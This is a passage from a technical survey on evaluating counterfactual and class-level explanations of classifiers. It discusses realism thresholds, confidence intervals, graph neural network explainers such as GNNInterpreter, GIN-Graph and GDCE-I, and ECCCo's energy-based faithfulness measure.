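*Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a single input. Its search keeps a Pareto set, which contains every counterfactual that no other candidate beats on one objective without losing on another. The user can then compare different trade-offs between realism, size of change and effect on the classifier. But being in the set doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual is realistic or that the classifier agrees with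 it. For example, the unedited input always qualifies because no other candidate has a smaller change.

Two averages, whether plotted as curves or listed in a table, don't show whether the same explanations passed both checks. Plotting the joint pass rate against editing strength supplies this information. The rate starts near zero, because the weakest edits don't flip the classifier's decision, then rises, and usually falls again once heavy editing damages the images. The peak on any one set of inputs will be partly luck, so the tester can pick the best strength on one set and report the joint pass rate on another.

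### Setting thresholds and attaching an interval

The tester can set the realism threshold using held-out real examples of the target class. With $\alpha=0.05$, an explanation passes unless it scores worse than about 95% of them, so about 95% of real examples would pass. If the tester adds another measure with the same $\alpha$, between 90% and 95% of real examples pass both. A threshold from 200 examples is rough because it depends on the worst ten, and it could plausibly reject anywhere from 2% to 8% of all real examples. Using 2,000 examples narrows that range to about 4% to 6%.

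The agreement threshold $\tau$ depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the decision flips, the classifier's own decision threshold is enough. If the claim is that the classifier treats the image like an ordinary seven, the tester can set $\tau$ so that 95% of held-out sevens receive a higher probability. If the classifier misreads more than 5% of real sevens, this value will fall below the decision threshold, which should then be used instead.

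A further batch of real examples should then go through both checks, and their joint pass rate serves as a ceiling for the generator's. If only 91% of real sevens pass, a generator with a joint pass rate of 88% is doing well. The ceiling also shows when a threshold is too strict. Wielopolski and colleagues use the median density as their threshold, so the ceiling could be no higher than about 50%, because about half of real examples fall below the median.

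As in any realism check, the tester should select the real examples by their true labels. Furman and colleagues instead fit their density model to data labelled by the classifier being explained, so the model can learn to accept that classifier's mistakes as realistic.

The joint pass rate is a proportion, so the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, applies to it:

$$\frac{J+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{J(1-J)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}},\qquad z=1.96\ \text{for 95% confidence}.$$

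For the invented example it gives 73.3% to 78.5% for Method A and 77.4% to 82.4% for Method B. These intervals overlap slightly, but they ignore the fact that both methods worked on the same inputs. Suppose B passes on 130 inputs where A fails, and A passes on 90 where B fails. Writing $b$ and $c$ for these counts, the difference between the methods is

$$\frac{b-c}{N}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}\,,$$

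which is 4.0 percentage points with an interval from 1.1 to 6.9. B's lead is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which inputs were in the test.

These formulas treat every attempt as independent. If the generator makes nine explanations for each image, one for each of the other digits, the tester should resample whole images at random many times and recalculate the rate each time. Resampling the real examples each time as well accounts for the uncertainty in the thresholds.

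None of these intervals shows how the results would vary with a different classifier. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five classifiers on each dataset and measured uncertainty by the spread of results across the five, because all the results for one classifier depend on that classifier. This step is necessary in a paper that recommends a generator for general use, but not in an audit of a single deployed model.

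## A worked case: explaining the classes of a graph classifier

A class-level explanation has no original input to compare it with, so assessing it depends heavily on the reference data and on how the tester scores resemblance to those data. Graph classifiers are a convenient case to work through because a reader can count the edges of a small graph and calculate its score by hand.

A graph neural network gives each node a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. It then pools the node vectors into a single vector for the whole graph, called the embedding, and a last layer turns the embedding into class scores. Wang and Shen trained such a network on MUTAG, a dataset of compounds that average about 18 atoms and 20 bonds. The network classified 94.7% of the test compounds correctly. Mutagenic compounds tend to contain more nitro groups (a nitrogen atom with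 two oxygens, NO₂), while rings of carbon atoms are common in both classes.

They also made three synthetic collections in which the rule for each class is known exactly. In Shape, most graphs are lollipops, wheels, grids or stars. In Motif, a graph of about 57 nodes belongs to a class if it contains a particular small pattern, such as a five-node "house" or House-X, a house with crossed diagonals. In Cyclicity, edges are red or green, and the class depends on whether the graph has a cycle of a single colour.

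### Class score plus embedding similarity

GNNInterpreter, the method that Wang and Shen proposed, searches for a graph $g$ that maximises

$$\phi_c(g)+w\,\cos\big(\psi(g),\,\bar\psi_c\big).$$

Here $\phi_c(g)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ before it becomes a probability, $\psi(g)$ is the graph's embedding, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in that class. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and $w$ sets how much this similarity counts. An edge is either present or absent, so gradients can't adjust it directly. The method instead learns a probability for every possible edge and node type, then samples a graph. Further penalties keep the graph small and connected.

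The similarity term is meant to keep the search near real data. When Wang and Shen removed it for the Mutagen class, the class score rose considerably, but the nitro groups disappeared from the graphs. With the term, the explanation they show for that class has five nitro groups, and the one for non-mutagens has no oxygen. The average class probability over 1,000 generated graphs was 1.000 for both classes.

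An embedding contains only what the classifier has computed about a graph, which need not include the rules of chemistry. In *MAGE*, Yu and Gao (2024) ran GNNInterpreter on Mutagenicity, another collection of compounds with the same two classes. The graphs it generated had an average class probability of 92.4%, but only 16% were chemically valid molecules. By comparison, 29.5% of the graphs from XGNN were valid. XGNN is an older method that builds a graph atom by atom and limits the number of bonds per atom. Yu and Gao's own method assembles molecules from fragments of real ones, and all of its outputs were valid. Because the construction is designed to guarantee validity, this result is weak evidence that the molecules resemble real ones in other respects.

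### A third term for the number of edges

GIN-Graph, the 2025 method of Yue and colleagues, replaces the similarity term with a GAN. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a table of edges and a table of node types, and the discriminator $D$ scores the result for realism. The generator minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_z\big[D(G(z))\big]+\lambda\,L_c\big(f(G(z)),\,c\big),$$

where $L_c$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the target class. The discriminator is a separate network from the explained classifier, so it can object to a graph that the classifier accepts.

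A failure on MUTAG prompted the change. The near-complete graph and the simple chain described earlier had class probabilities of almost 100%, and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the class average. Both quantities that GNNInterpreter maximises were therefore high for graphs that explain nothing.

These graphs do stand out in their number of edges per node, $x=e/n$. (Yue and colleagues call this the average degree, a term that usually means twice this number.) Among real non-mutagens, $x$ has a mean $\mu$ of 1.12 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of only 0.044. A bell-shaped curve turns the distance from the mean into a degree score, which is 1 at the mean and falls towards 0 on either side:

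$$d=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The validation score combines this with the embedding similarity $s$ and the class probability $p$:

$$v=\sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d}=(s\,p)^{1/3}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{6}\Big(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^{2}\Big).$$

This is the geometric mean of the three parts. The table applies the formula to ten-node graphs, assuming a similarity of 0.9 and a probability of 1.

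| Graph | Edges | Edges per node | Standard deviations from the mean | Degree score | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 9 | 0.9 | −5.0 | 0.000004 | 0.015 |
| Ring | 10 | 1.0 | −2.7 | 0.024 | 0.28 |
| Any graph with 11 edges | 11 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Any graph with 12 edges | 12 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Complete graph | 45 | 4.5 | 76.8 | 0 | 0 |

GIN-Graph also filters out any graph more than three standard deviations from the mean. Among ten-node graphs, only those with 10, 11 or 12 edges pass.

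The score is low for both kinds of failure it was designed to detect, but it is extremely sensitive to the edge count. Adding one edge to the ring, with no other change, raises the score from 0.28 to 0.93. A deviation of 0.05 edges per node from the mean, which is half an edge in a ten-node graph, lowers the score by about a fifth. Halving the similarity from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers it by only about as much.

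The score penalizes small graphs most, because each edge changes their ratio of edges to nodes more. The mean and standard deviation come from whole molecules, which average 18 atoms, so adding or removing one bond usually shifts the ratio by little more than one standard deviation. In a ten-node graph, one edge shifts it by 2.3 standard deviations. A nitro group alone has three atoms and two bonds, or 0.67 edges per node, and would score almost zero with these settings. Yet Yue and colleagues give it as an example of a useful small-scale explanation.

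The degree score does not depend on where the edges are. A connected graph with $n$ nodes and $r$ independent rings has $n-1+r$ edges, so for a given $n$ the score depends only on the number of rings. Naphthalene, a molecule with two fused carbon rings, has ten carbon atoms and eleven bonds between them. A graph in which one carbon atom is bonded to nine others, with two more bonds among those nine, has the same counts. It is chemically impossible, but it would also score 0.93 if the classifier gave it the same similarity and probability.

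The other two parts of the score, similarity and probability, come from the classifier being explained. The validation score therefore contains two measures of the classifier's response and one very coarse measure of data realism.

### What the scores showed

Yue and colleagues compared GIN-Graph with GNNInterpreter on the same classifiers. They tried 1,000 combinations of settings for GNNInterpreter and gave it twice the training time. For the comparison, they widened GIN-Graph's filter to five standard deviations so that it would not remove low-scoring graphs automatically. The table gives the average validation score of each method's ten best and hundred best graphs for some of the classes.

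| Data | Class | GIN-Graph, top 10 | GNNInterpreter, top 10 | GIN-Graph, top 100 | GNNInterpreter, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Mutagen | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.417 |
| | Non-Mutagen | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| Shape | Wheel | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.765 | 0.486 |
| Motif | House | 0.970 | 0.119 | 0.748 | 0.012 |
| | Complete graph on five nodes | 0.813 | 0.477 | 0.698 | 0.049 |
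| Cyclicity | Red Cyclic | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.606 | 0.260 |
| | Green Cyclic | 0.007 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| | Acyclic | 0.004 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

GIN-Graph scores higher than GNNInterpreter everywhere except on Wheel's top ten. The gap is largest on Motif, where GNNInterpreter scores 0.119 for House, which means the components of the score multiply to about 0.0017. If the classifier's similarity and probability were both perfect, GNNInterpreter's best graphs would be about 3.6 standard deviations from the typical edge count.

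The conditions of the comparison may explain some of that gap. Wang and Shen had reported a House explanation that matched the motif exactly, but the original datasets were lost, and Yue and colleagues could not reproduce all the earlier results. GIN-Graph also learned from specially trimmed versions of the Motif and Cyclicity graphs, which made small patterns easier to generate.

On MUTAG, the explanations were incomplete despite their high scores. Nitro groups and amino groups (NH₂) are both strong evidence of mutagenicity, but neither method's explanations showed this. The averages cover only the best-scoring graphs, and not all real molecules would score that high. If the edge ratios of real non-mutagens follow a bell curve, their average validation score could be no higher than about 0.87, even with perfect similarity and probability. GIN-Graph's top-ten average of 0.971 is therefore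 higher than typical real molecules would score, much as some counterfactuals have a higher density than real data.

The Cyclicity results are harder to reconcile with the assessment by Yue and colleagues, who call GIN-Graph's explanations of Green Cyclic and Acyclic acceptable and valid. The ten best explanations average 0.007 for Green Cyclic and 0.004 for Acyclic. An unusual edge count alone cannot explain scores this low, because a graph at the filter's limit of five standard deviations would still score 0.0155 with perfect similarity and probability. If the filter worked as described, the product of similarity and probability was typically below 0.1 for the best Green Cyclic graphs, and lower still for Acyclic. Either the classifier mostly did not assign these graphs to the target class, or their embeddings were unlike those of the class. The judgement by eye and the score cannot both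 be right, so the class probability would have been worth reporting separately to support a claim about what this classifier responds to.

### When the right pattern looks unrealistic

With the Motif data, one can test whether the classifier relies on the planted patterns. Yue and colleagues measured accuracies between 99.13% and 100% in the four classes for graphs with their motifs intact. After they cut the motifs out, accuracy dropped to 0.17% for House and to zero for the other three classes. A good classifier should behave this way, because a graph without its motif no longer belongs to its old class. The drop also confirms that the classifier's decisions depend on the motif.

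They then passed the bare motifs through the classifier and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions with those of full graphs. None of the motifs lay near the clusters of full graphs. A motif has four or five nodes and a full graph has more than 50, so the classifier's training data contained nothing like a bare motif. A search that rewards similarity to the average embedding will therefore tend to move away from the bare motif, which is the pattern an auditor would most like to see.

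A flat plot can distort distances, but separate measurements on molecules also show a gap between explanatory fragments and whole graphs. *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares fragments already known to determine each label with the complete graphs, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on three properties: the number of neighbours per node, the tendency of neighbours to connect to each other, and the graph's spectrum, which summarises its overall structure. On the data the paper calls MUTAG, which its citation identifies as the Mutagenicity collection, the three discrepancies added up to 1.032. On compounds labelled by whether they contain both an alkane and a carbonyl group, the total was 1.479. A correct explanation can therefore fail a realism test that compares it with whole graphs, simply because it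 is a fragment.

A strange-looking fragment can still describe the classifier accurately. Wang and Shen's explanation for House-X did not match the planted motif, yet its class probability was 1. From its structure, they guessed that the classifier relied on how many neighbours the nodes of each colour had, rather than on the complete pattern. They found eight false motifs that satisfy this rule and attached each of them, and the true motif, to the same 5,000 base graphs. The classifier labelled 99.8% of the graphs with the true motif as House-X, but also between 55% and 88% of the graphs with a false one.

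This classifier's test accuracy of 99.6% did not reveal the problem. Cutting out the motif would not have revealed it either, because that removes the true pattern and the partial features together. The odd explanation led to a testable prediction about the classifier, and the prediction was largely correct. Rejecting the explanation because it didn't resemble the planted House-X would have hidden the fault.

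### Trimming the graphs or filling in the rest

One remedy is to make the reference data smaller. Yue and colleagues prune each training graph to discard nodes that the prediction doesn't need, repeatedly removing a share of the nodes and rerunning the classifier. (They write that a removal counts as successful if the class probability falls, which is presumably a slip, because that rule would favour removing the motif.) On the Motif data, up to 20 successful removals of 10% each left the motifs intact and no longer dominated by other nodes. The embeddings of bare motifs were then closer to their clusters, though even 50 removals never isolated a motif completely.

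Pruning worked less well on MUTAG. The pruned graphs tended to keep the nitro group, but pruning often broke the carbon rings, so a generator trained on them could learn to produce unrealistic compounds. Pruning also weakens the realism check, because what remains in the reference data depends partly on the classifier. If the classifier doesn't use a chemically important feature, the pruned graphs may lack that feature, and an explanation without it will then pass the check.

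ProxyExplainer, the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, gives the classifier a proxy graph instead of the bare fragment. To build the proxy for a given compound, it selects a candidate fragment, rebuilds it with one autoencoder, uses another to generate a variation on the rest of the compound, and then combines the two. The total MMD fell from 1.032 for the correct fragments to 0.317 for the proxies on Mutagenicity, and from 1.479 to 0.237 on the alkane–carbonyl data. On Mutagenicity, however, the proxies did slightly worse on connections between neighbours (0.009 against 0.003).

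The explanations improved as well. The researchers scored how well each method ranked the edges of the correct fragment above all others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. On Mutagenicity, ProxyExplainer scored 0.977 and the best of five other methods scored 0.863. But ProxyExplainer's proxies need an original graph to supply the rest of the structure, so the method explains single predictions, not whole classes.

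*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the same problem, that a classifier's response to an isolated fragment is unreliable, by retraining a surrogate network on graphs weighted by the explanation. This may help find a better fragment, but the final check still has to be run on the classifier being explained.

Wang and Shen's House-X experiment provides a workable check for a class-level fragment. The tester attaches the fragment to many real graphs from outside the class and counts how many the classifier then assigns to that class. Fragments of the same size that lack the supposed feature should serve as a control, because attaching anything to a graph may change the prediction. This tests the fragment's effect in realistic surroundings, and the fragment itself need not resemble a complete graph.

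### Generating complete graphs by diffusion

Diffusion models avoid the mismatch in size by generating whole graphs. *D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds and removes edges at random until only noise is left, and trains a network to recover the original graph. To explain a class, the method starts from a random graph and uses this network to generate several clean versions. It keeps the version with the highest probability for the class under the explained classifier, adds slightly less noise than before, and repeats. For a counterfactual, the training loss also penalizes keeping the original class.

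On Mutag, six-node explanations from D4Explainer had an average class probability of 0.832, against 0.523 for XGNN. With eight nodes, the figures were 0.920 and 0.875. Repeating the cycle 10 times instead of 100 cut D4Explainer's six-node result to 0.524. Although the method is designed to stay close to the data, the main comparison of class-level explanations measures only class probability and density. Density is the number of edges divided by the square of the number of nodes. Low density doesn't show that an explanation is realistic, since a chain has very few edges. The study measured MMD for counterfactuals, and D4Explainer had the lowest total on two of three molecular datasets and the second lowest on Mutag.

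In *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, Das and Heindorf (2025) separate the two requirements more strictly. Their generator learns from the data and produces graphs without guidance from the classifier, so the classifier cannot bias it towards flawed graphs. They discard any graph that connects node types in ways the dataset does not allow, then choose the remaining graph with the highest class probability. A flawed graph that passes this filter can still be chosen if it scores highest. Unlike D4Explainer, the method also generates node attributes, such as an author's keywords in a citation network.

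### Replaying the noise

A diffusion method published in August 2026 makes counterfactuals, and its evaluation comes close to a joint check. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, call it GDCE-I. It can change atoms, bonds and bond types, and works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model to generate graphs of a requested class, using the explained classifier's predictions as labels.
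2. Add noise to the original molecule step by step and save every version.
3. Work backwards through the saved versions. At each step, the diffusion model gives each possible atom or bond type $k$ a probability $p_k$, and the choice is the type with the largest $\log p_k+g_k$, where $g_k$ is random noise. Calculate noise values that make the model retrace the saved versions exactly.
4. Replay the same noise while requesting the target class.
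5. Begin the replay from a version with little noise, and move to noisier ones only until the classifier's decision flips.

Suppose that carbon has a probability of 0.7 and nitrogen 0.3 at some position, with noise values of 0.5 and 0.2. Adding each noise value to the natural log of its probability gives 0.14 for carbon and −1.00 for nitrogen, so the atom is carbon. If the target class changes the probabilities to 0.5 each and the noise stays the same, the atom is still carbon, but at 0.4 for carbon and 0.6 for nitrogen it becomes nitrogen. Small shifts in probability therefore leave the molecule unchanged.

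Bechtoldt and Bender ran all methods against the same classifier and converted every output to a proper graph before scoring it. They tested whether each flip transferred to a retrained copy of the classifier, as in the non-adversarial rate, and whether chemistry software accepted the result as a valid molecule. The table gives results on Mutagenicity as percentages of all attempts. CF² only deletes bonds, while XPlore can also add them.

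| Method | Flipped the classifier | Flipped both networks | Flipped both and chemically valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| XPlore | 92.2 | 58.6 | 5.0 |
| D4Explainer | 13.8 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GDCE-I | 97.0 | 88.6 | 74.4 |

XPlore's flip rate is close to GDCE-I's, but almost none of XPlore's outputs pass all three checks. This may be partly because XPlore doesn't specify bond types and the researchers made every added bond a single bond. D4Explainer's flip rate is low partly because this study required each edge to be either present or absent, whereas D4Explainer's own evaluation allows edges to be partly present.

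Chemical validity is a weaker test than resemblance to real data. Nearly all of CF²'s transferable flips were valid, even though it deleted about 60% of the bonds on average. Deleting bonds seldom breaks the limits on how many bonds an atom can have, but it can leave a collection of fragments unlike anything in the dataset. The software accepts 97.6% of the real Mutagenicity molecules as valid, so GDCE-I's 74.4% is well below the rate for real data. On another dataset, where molecules are labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring, GDCE-I's rate was 36.0%, compared with 89.1% for the real molecules.

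The noise replay contributed little to these results. When the researchers used fresh random noise instead, GDCE-I flipped every molecule, and 87.6% of attempts flipped both networks, compared with 88.6% for the full method. Most of the benefit seems to come from the diffusion model and from stopping at the first flip. The strength of guidance towards the target class had a clearer effect. Raising it from the lowest to the highest of three settings increased the flip rate from 74.0% to 99.8%, but the share of flips that were valid molecules fell from 85.2% to 77.6%. The middle setting produced the most valid flips, in 81.6% of attempts.

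Two further tests measured what GDCE-I changed. Among 116 molecules that had a nitro group on a benzene ring and that the classifier called mutagenic, GDCE-I flipped the classifier's prediction for 115, and 93.0% of the counterfactuals altered that group. This fits the classifier's behaviour, since it predicted that 94.6% of all molecules with the group were mutagenic. But the diffusion model had learned from the same predictions, so the edits may reflect its own associations and not the classifier's. The same doubt applies to the enlarged hearts in Singla and colleagues' work.

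The benzene data allow a firmer check because the correct rule is known and the classifier had a test accuracy of 100%. Of the valid counterfactuals, 86.4% had gained or lost a benzene ring as the target class required. Every failure occurred when the method was supposed to create a ring, so the classifier had classified some valid molecules as containing benzene when they did not, despite its perfect test accuracy. The 86.4% figure excludes invalid molecules, which made up more than two-thirds of attempts with this classifier.

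Bechtoldt and Bender do not expect their method to suit synthetic graphs with planted motifs. A diffusion model can learn the chemical rules that restrict which atoms and bonds go together, but a random graph with a motif attached has much less structure to learn. For data like Motif, attaching candidate patterns to base graphs takes less computation and tests the classifier's rule more directly.

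## When the classifier's idea of a class is unrealistic

A generator trained on photographs of faces can make a face look older by adding wrinkles, grey hair and a looser jaw, even if the classifier responds only to the hair. The wrinkles and jaw are realistic but don't affect the classifier's decision. An explanation made from the classifier alone avoids this problem, but it will look crude or mistaken if the classifier has learned a crude or mistaken version of "old".

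Ignoring either the classifier or the data is risky. SCE's counterfactuals became much less useful for repairing a classifier without the diffusion model that kept them near the data. But a search that favours typical graphs tends to miss the bare motifs that a graph classifier relies on.

### Two distributions for one class

Altmeyer and colleagues express the conflict by defining plausibility and faithfulness with different distributions. Plausibility is the class-specific realism condition, $x'\sim p(x\mid y^{+})$. Faithfulness replaces the real distribution with $p_\theta(x\mid y^{+})$, the distribution implied by the classifier's weights $\theta$.

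An ordinary classifier has no obvious distribution of this kind, because it takes an input and returns class probabilities. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) constructs one from the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If $\ell_y(x)$ is the logit for class $y$, then

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\ell_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k(x)}},\qquad p_\theta(x\mid y)=\frac{e^{\ell_y(x)}}{Z_y}.$$

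Softmax, the formula for $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, compares the logits of different classes for one input, while the formula for $p_\theta(x\mid y)$ compares the logits of one class for different inputs. In the second formula, $Z_y$ makes the total probability one. If "seven" has a logit of 8 for one image and 5 for another, the first image is about 20 ($e^3$) times as likely under the implied distribution of sevens.

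Nobody can calculate $Z_y$ for images, but Langevin sampling doesn't need it. The sampler starts from a random input $x_0$ and repeats the step

$$x_{j+1}=x_j+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x\,\ell_{y^{+}}(x_j)+\epsilon\,r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is Gaussian noise. The gradient moves the input towards a higher target logit, and the noise spreads the samples across the distribution so that they don't all collect at its peaks. With tiny steps and enough of them, the result is a genuine draw from $p_\theta(x\mid y^{+})$.

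In practice, the samples are only a rough guide to this distribution. Altmeyer and colleagues take 500 steps with a gradient multiplier of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Under the formula, that multiplier would go with a standard deviation of about 1.4, 140 times as large. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the procedure without noise finds the peaks of the density. The samples therefore mostly show where the logit is high, not the full range of inputs that the classifier associates with the class. For tabular data, there may be no distribution to sample. If the logit keeps rising as some feature grows, $Z_y$ is infinite, and where the sampler stops depends on the number of steps.

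Altmeyer and colleagues calculate unfaithfulness in the same way as implausibility, as an average distance from the counterfactual to a set $S$ of reference points:

$$D(x',S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}d(x',s).$$

For unfaithfulness, $S$ contains Langevin samples (ten per counterfactual on real data) instead of real examples of the target class. Lower is better for both scores. An average distance favours central points, even where there are no data. If a class forms a ring of radius 1, the average distance to the ring is 1 from its empty centre and about 1.27 from a point on the ring.

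### ECCCo and its results

The generator that Altmeyer and colleagues propose is called ECCCo, short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals. It looks for an input that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(f(x'),y^{+})+\lambda_1\,d(x',x)-\lambda_2\,\ell_{y^{+}}(x')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The classification and distance terms come from the 2017 formulation by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. The third term rewards a high target logit. In energy-based modelling, the energy is the negative logit, so this term lowers the counterfactual's energy.

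The last term, $\Omega$, penalises ambiguity using conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible classes instead of a single class. Suppose that, for 90% of held-out examples, the classifier gives the true class a probability of at least 20%. The prediction set for a new image then contains every class that meets this threshold. An image rated 55% "seven" and 40% "nine" gets both labels. The penalty is based on a smooth version of the set's size, so it pushes the search towards an image with only one label.

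ECCCo needs no generative model of the data. A variant, ECCCo+, searches only along the main directions in which the real data vary. REVISE, the comparison method with the most realistic output, searches the codes of a variational autoencoder. The table gives results for two classifiers on California Housing, a dataset of housing districts. The ordinary classifier is an ensemble of standard networks. The other is an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to use their logits both to classify inputs and to generate examples of each class.

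| Classifier | Generator | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | 2017 method | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | 2017 method | 1.71 | 0.99 |

With the ordinary networks, ECCCo's unfaithfulness is only 7% lower than REVISE's, but its implausibility is more than three times as high. Its counterfactuals are also less realistic than those of the 2017 method. The paper's claim that ECCCo substantially improves plausibility over this baseline on both main tabular datasets is true only for the joint energy models. With those models, ECCCo and REVISE score almost the same on California Housing. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, REVISE beats ECCCo on both measures (1.01 against 1.20 for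 unfaithfulness, and 0.63 against 0.78 for implausibility).

Even ECCCo's counterfactuals for the ordinary networks are closer on average to real examples (1.94) than to the classifier's own samples (3.69). The samples may lie far from anything the search reaches, or they may be widely scattered. It is hard to tell whether 3.69 is good without a baseline, such as the average distance between the samples themselves.

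On handwritten digits, the methods differ very little in unfaithfulness, now measured by structural dissimilarity between images. For a standard network, it ranges from 0.243 for ECCCo to 0.248 for REVISE. For a convolutional network, ECCCo, ECCCo+ and REVISE all score 0.248. The averages barely vary between runs, so the gap for the standard network is probably not due to chance, but a 2% difference in structural dissimilarity is weak evidence that one image explains the classifier better than another. The methods differ much more in implausibility, where ECCCo scores 0.420 and REVISE 0.301 for the standard network.

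Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible explanations of the data. The tabular results fit this claim, since ECCCo's realism improves greatly with the joint energy models. But the paper compares only a few kinds of network, and its evidence on faithfulness is partly circular. ECCCo raises the target logit, and the Langevin samples that determine its faithfulness score also have a high target logit. A good score may therefore show little more than that the search found inputs with a high target logit. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried penalising the unfaithfulness score directly, but dropped that version because it was slower and its counterfactuals were less realistic.

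*PACE* (2026), which generates counterfactuals under hand-written rules, acknowledges a similar circularity. It defines plausibility as obeying those rules, so its plausibility score is perfect by construction. The paper therefore also reports the average distance from each counterfactual to the five nearest training examples, which is 0.354 for PACE and 0.944 for an unconstrained search. ECCCo's faithfulness could be checked separately using a classifier with a planted shortcut.

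Bilkhoo and colleagues tested ECCCo on California Housing with their own ordinary network. On their local outlier score, where higher is better, ECCCo scored −0.61, the 2017 method 0.47 and their own method 0.72. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, only 79% of ECCCo's counterfactuals reached the target class. Bilkhoo and colleagues also object to ECCCo's use of conformal prediction. The guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that a new input comes from the same source as the held-out examples, but a counterfactual comes from a search, so a prediction set with one class does not guarantee that the classifier is reliable there. However, they did not measure faithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues would expect unrealistic counterfactuals from a network that had learned an unrealistic version of the class, so the poor realism scores do not refute them.

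### Identical predictions, different distributions

There is a more basic problem with the implied distribution. Suppose someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of softmax and cancels, so every predicted probability stays the same, as does the training loss. But the implied density of each class becomes

$$\tilde p_\theta(x\mid y)\;\propto\; e^{g(x)}\,p_\theta(x\mid y).$$

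Adding the same number to all of a classifier's logits doesn't change its predictions. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 12 and 10. But if we also use the logits to define a distribution over inputs for each class $y$, with density proportional to $\exp(\ell_y(x))$, then raising the logits by 10 for one input makes that input about 22,000 times as likely relative to inputs whose logits stay the same. The number added can differ between inputs, so adding $g(x)=\log q(x)-\ell_y(x)$ to every logit makes the implied distribution of class $y$ equal to any chosen density $q$. A digit classifier could therefore make the same predictions even if its implied distribution of sevens were the distribution of cat photographs.

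Srinivas and Fleuret use this argument to warn against explanations based on individual logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. A small change to the model left all its outputs the same but severely distorted heatmaps computed from the logits. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. ECCCo's logit term and the unfaithfulness score are vulnerable to the same manipulation.

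The implied distribution can also be poor without tampering. Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that it gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. They then trained two more versions, one with a penalty designed to worsen the implied distribution and one with a penalty on large gradients. The two versions had similar accuracies, at 74.9% and 76.6%, but a separate classifier recognised the intended class in 16.4% of the samples generated from the first and 80.1% of those from the second. The experiment shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the implied distribution, although it is not a pure case of a logit shift because the two networks' predictions differ.

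Replacing the logit with the logarithm of the predicted probability would remove the effect of $g$, but it would also remove the information that makes the measure useful. With equally common classes, the implied density is proportional to the product of two factors:

$$p_\theta(x\mid y)\;\propto\; p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\sum_k e^{\ell_k(x)}.$$

The predictions determine only $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. A measure based on that factor alone cannot distinguish a real seven from static if the classifier gives both a 99.9% probability of being a seven. The sum over logits can distinguish them, but the predictions do not determine that sum.

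It is reasonable to say that two joint energy models with different logits have learned different things, because their training fits the sum to real data. An ordinary classifier's training loss ignores the sum, which is a by-product of the architecture, the starting weights and other details of training. The unfaithfulness score then describes the network's internal scores, which may not be relevant to its decisions. A tester can check this by subtracting the average logit from all the logits of each input and repeating the measurement. If the ranking of the generators changes, the original ranking depended on something that has no effect on the decisions.

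Another of Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments suggests that explanations made from the classifier alone may not describe it best. They used gradients to rank the pixels of each image, replaced the least important ones with the image's average colour and measured their ordinary network's accuracy on the altered images. Gradients from the two networks trained to be smoother or closer to the data were better at identifying pixels unimportant to the ordinary network than its own gradients were.

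### When the two aims coincide

A search that follows the classifier's gradient will stay near real data if the gradient points along the data manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, relate this to a form of robustness. They add a small random disturbance $u$ to a real input and separate out $u_{\text{off}}$, the part perpendicular to the manifold. They then measure how much of the change in the classifier's output comes from that part:

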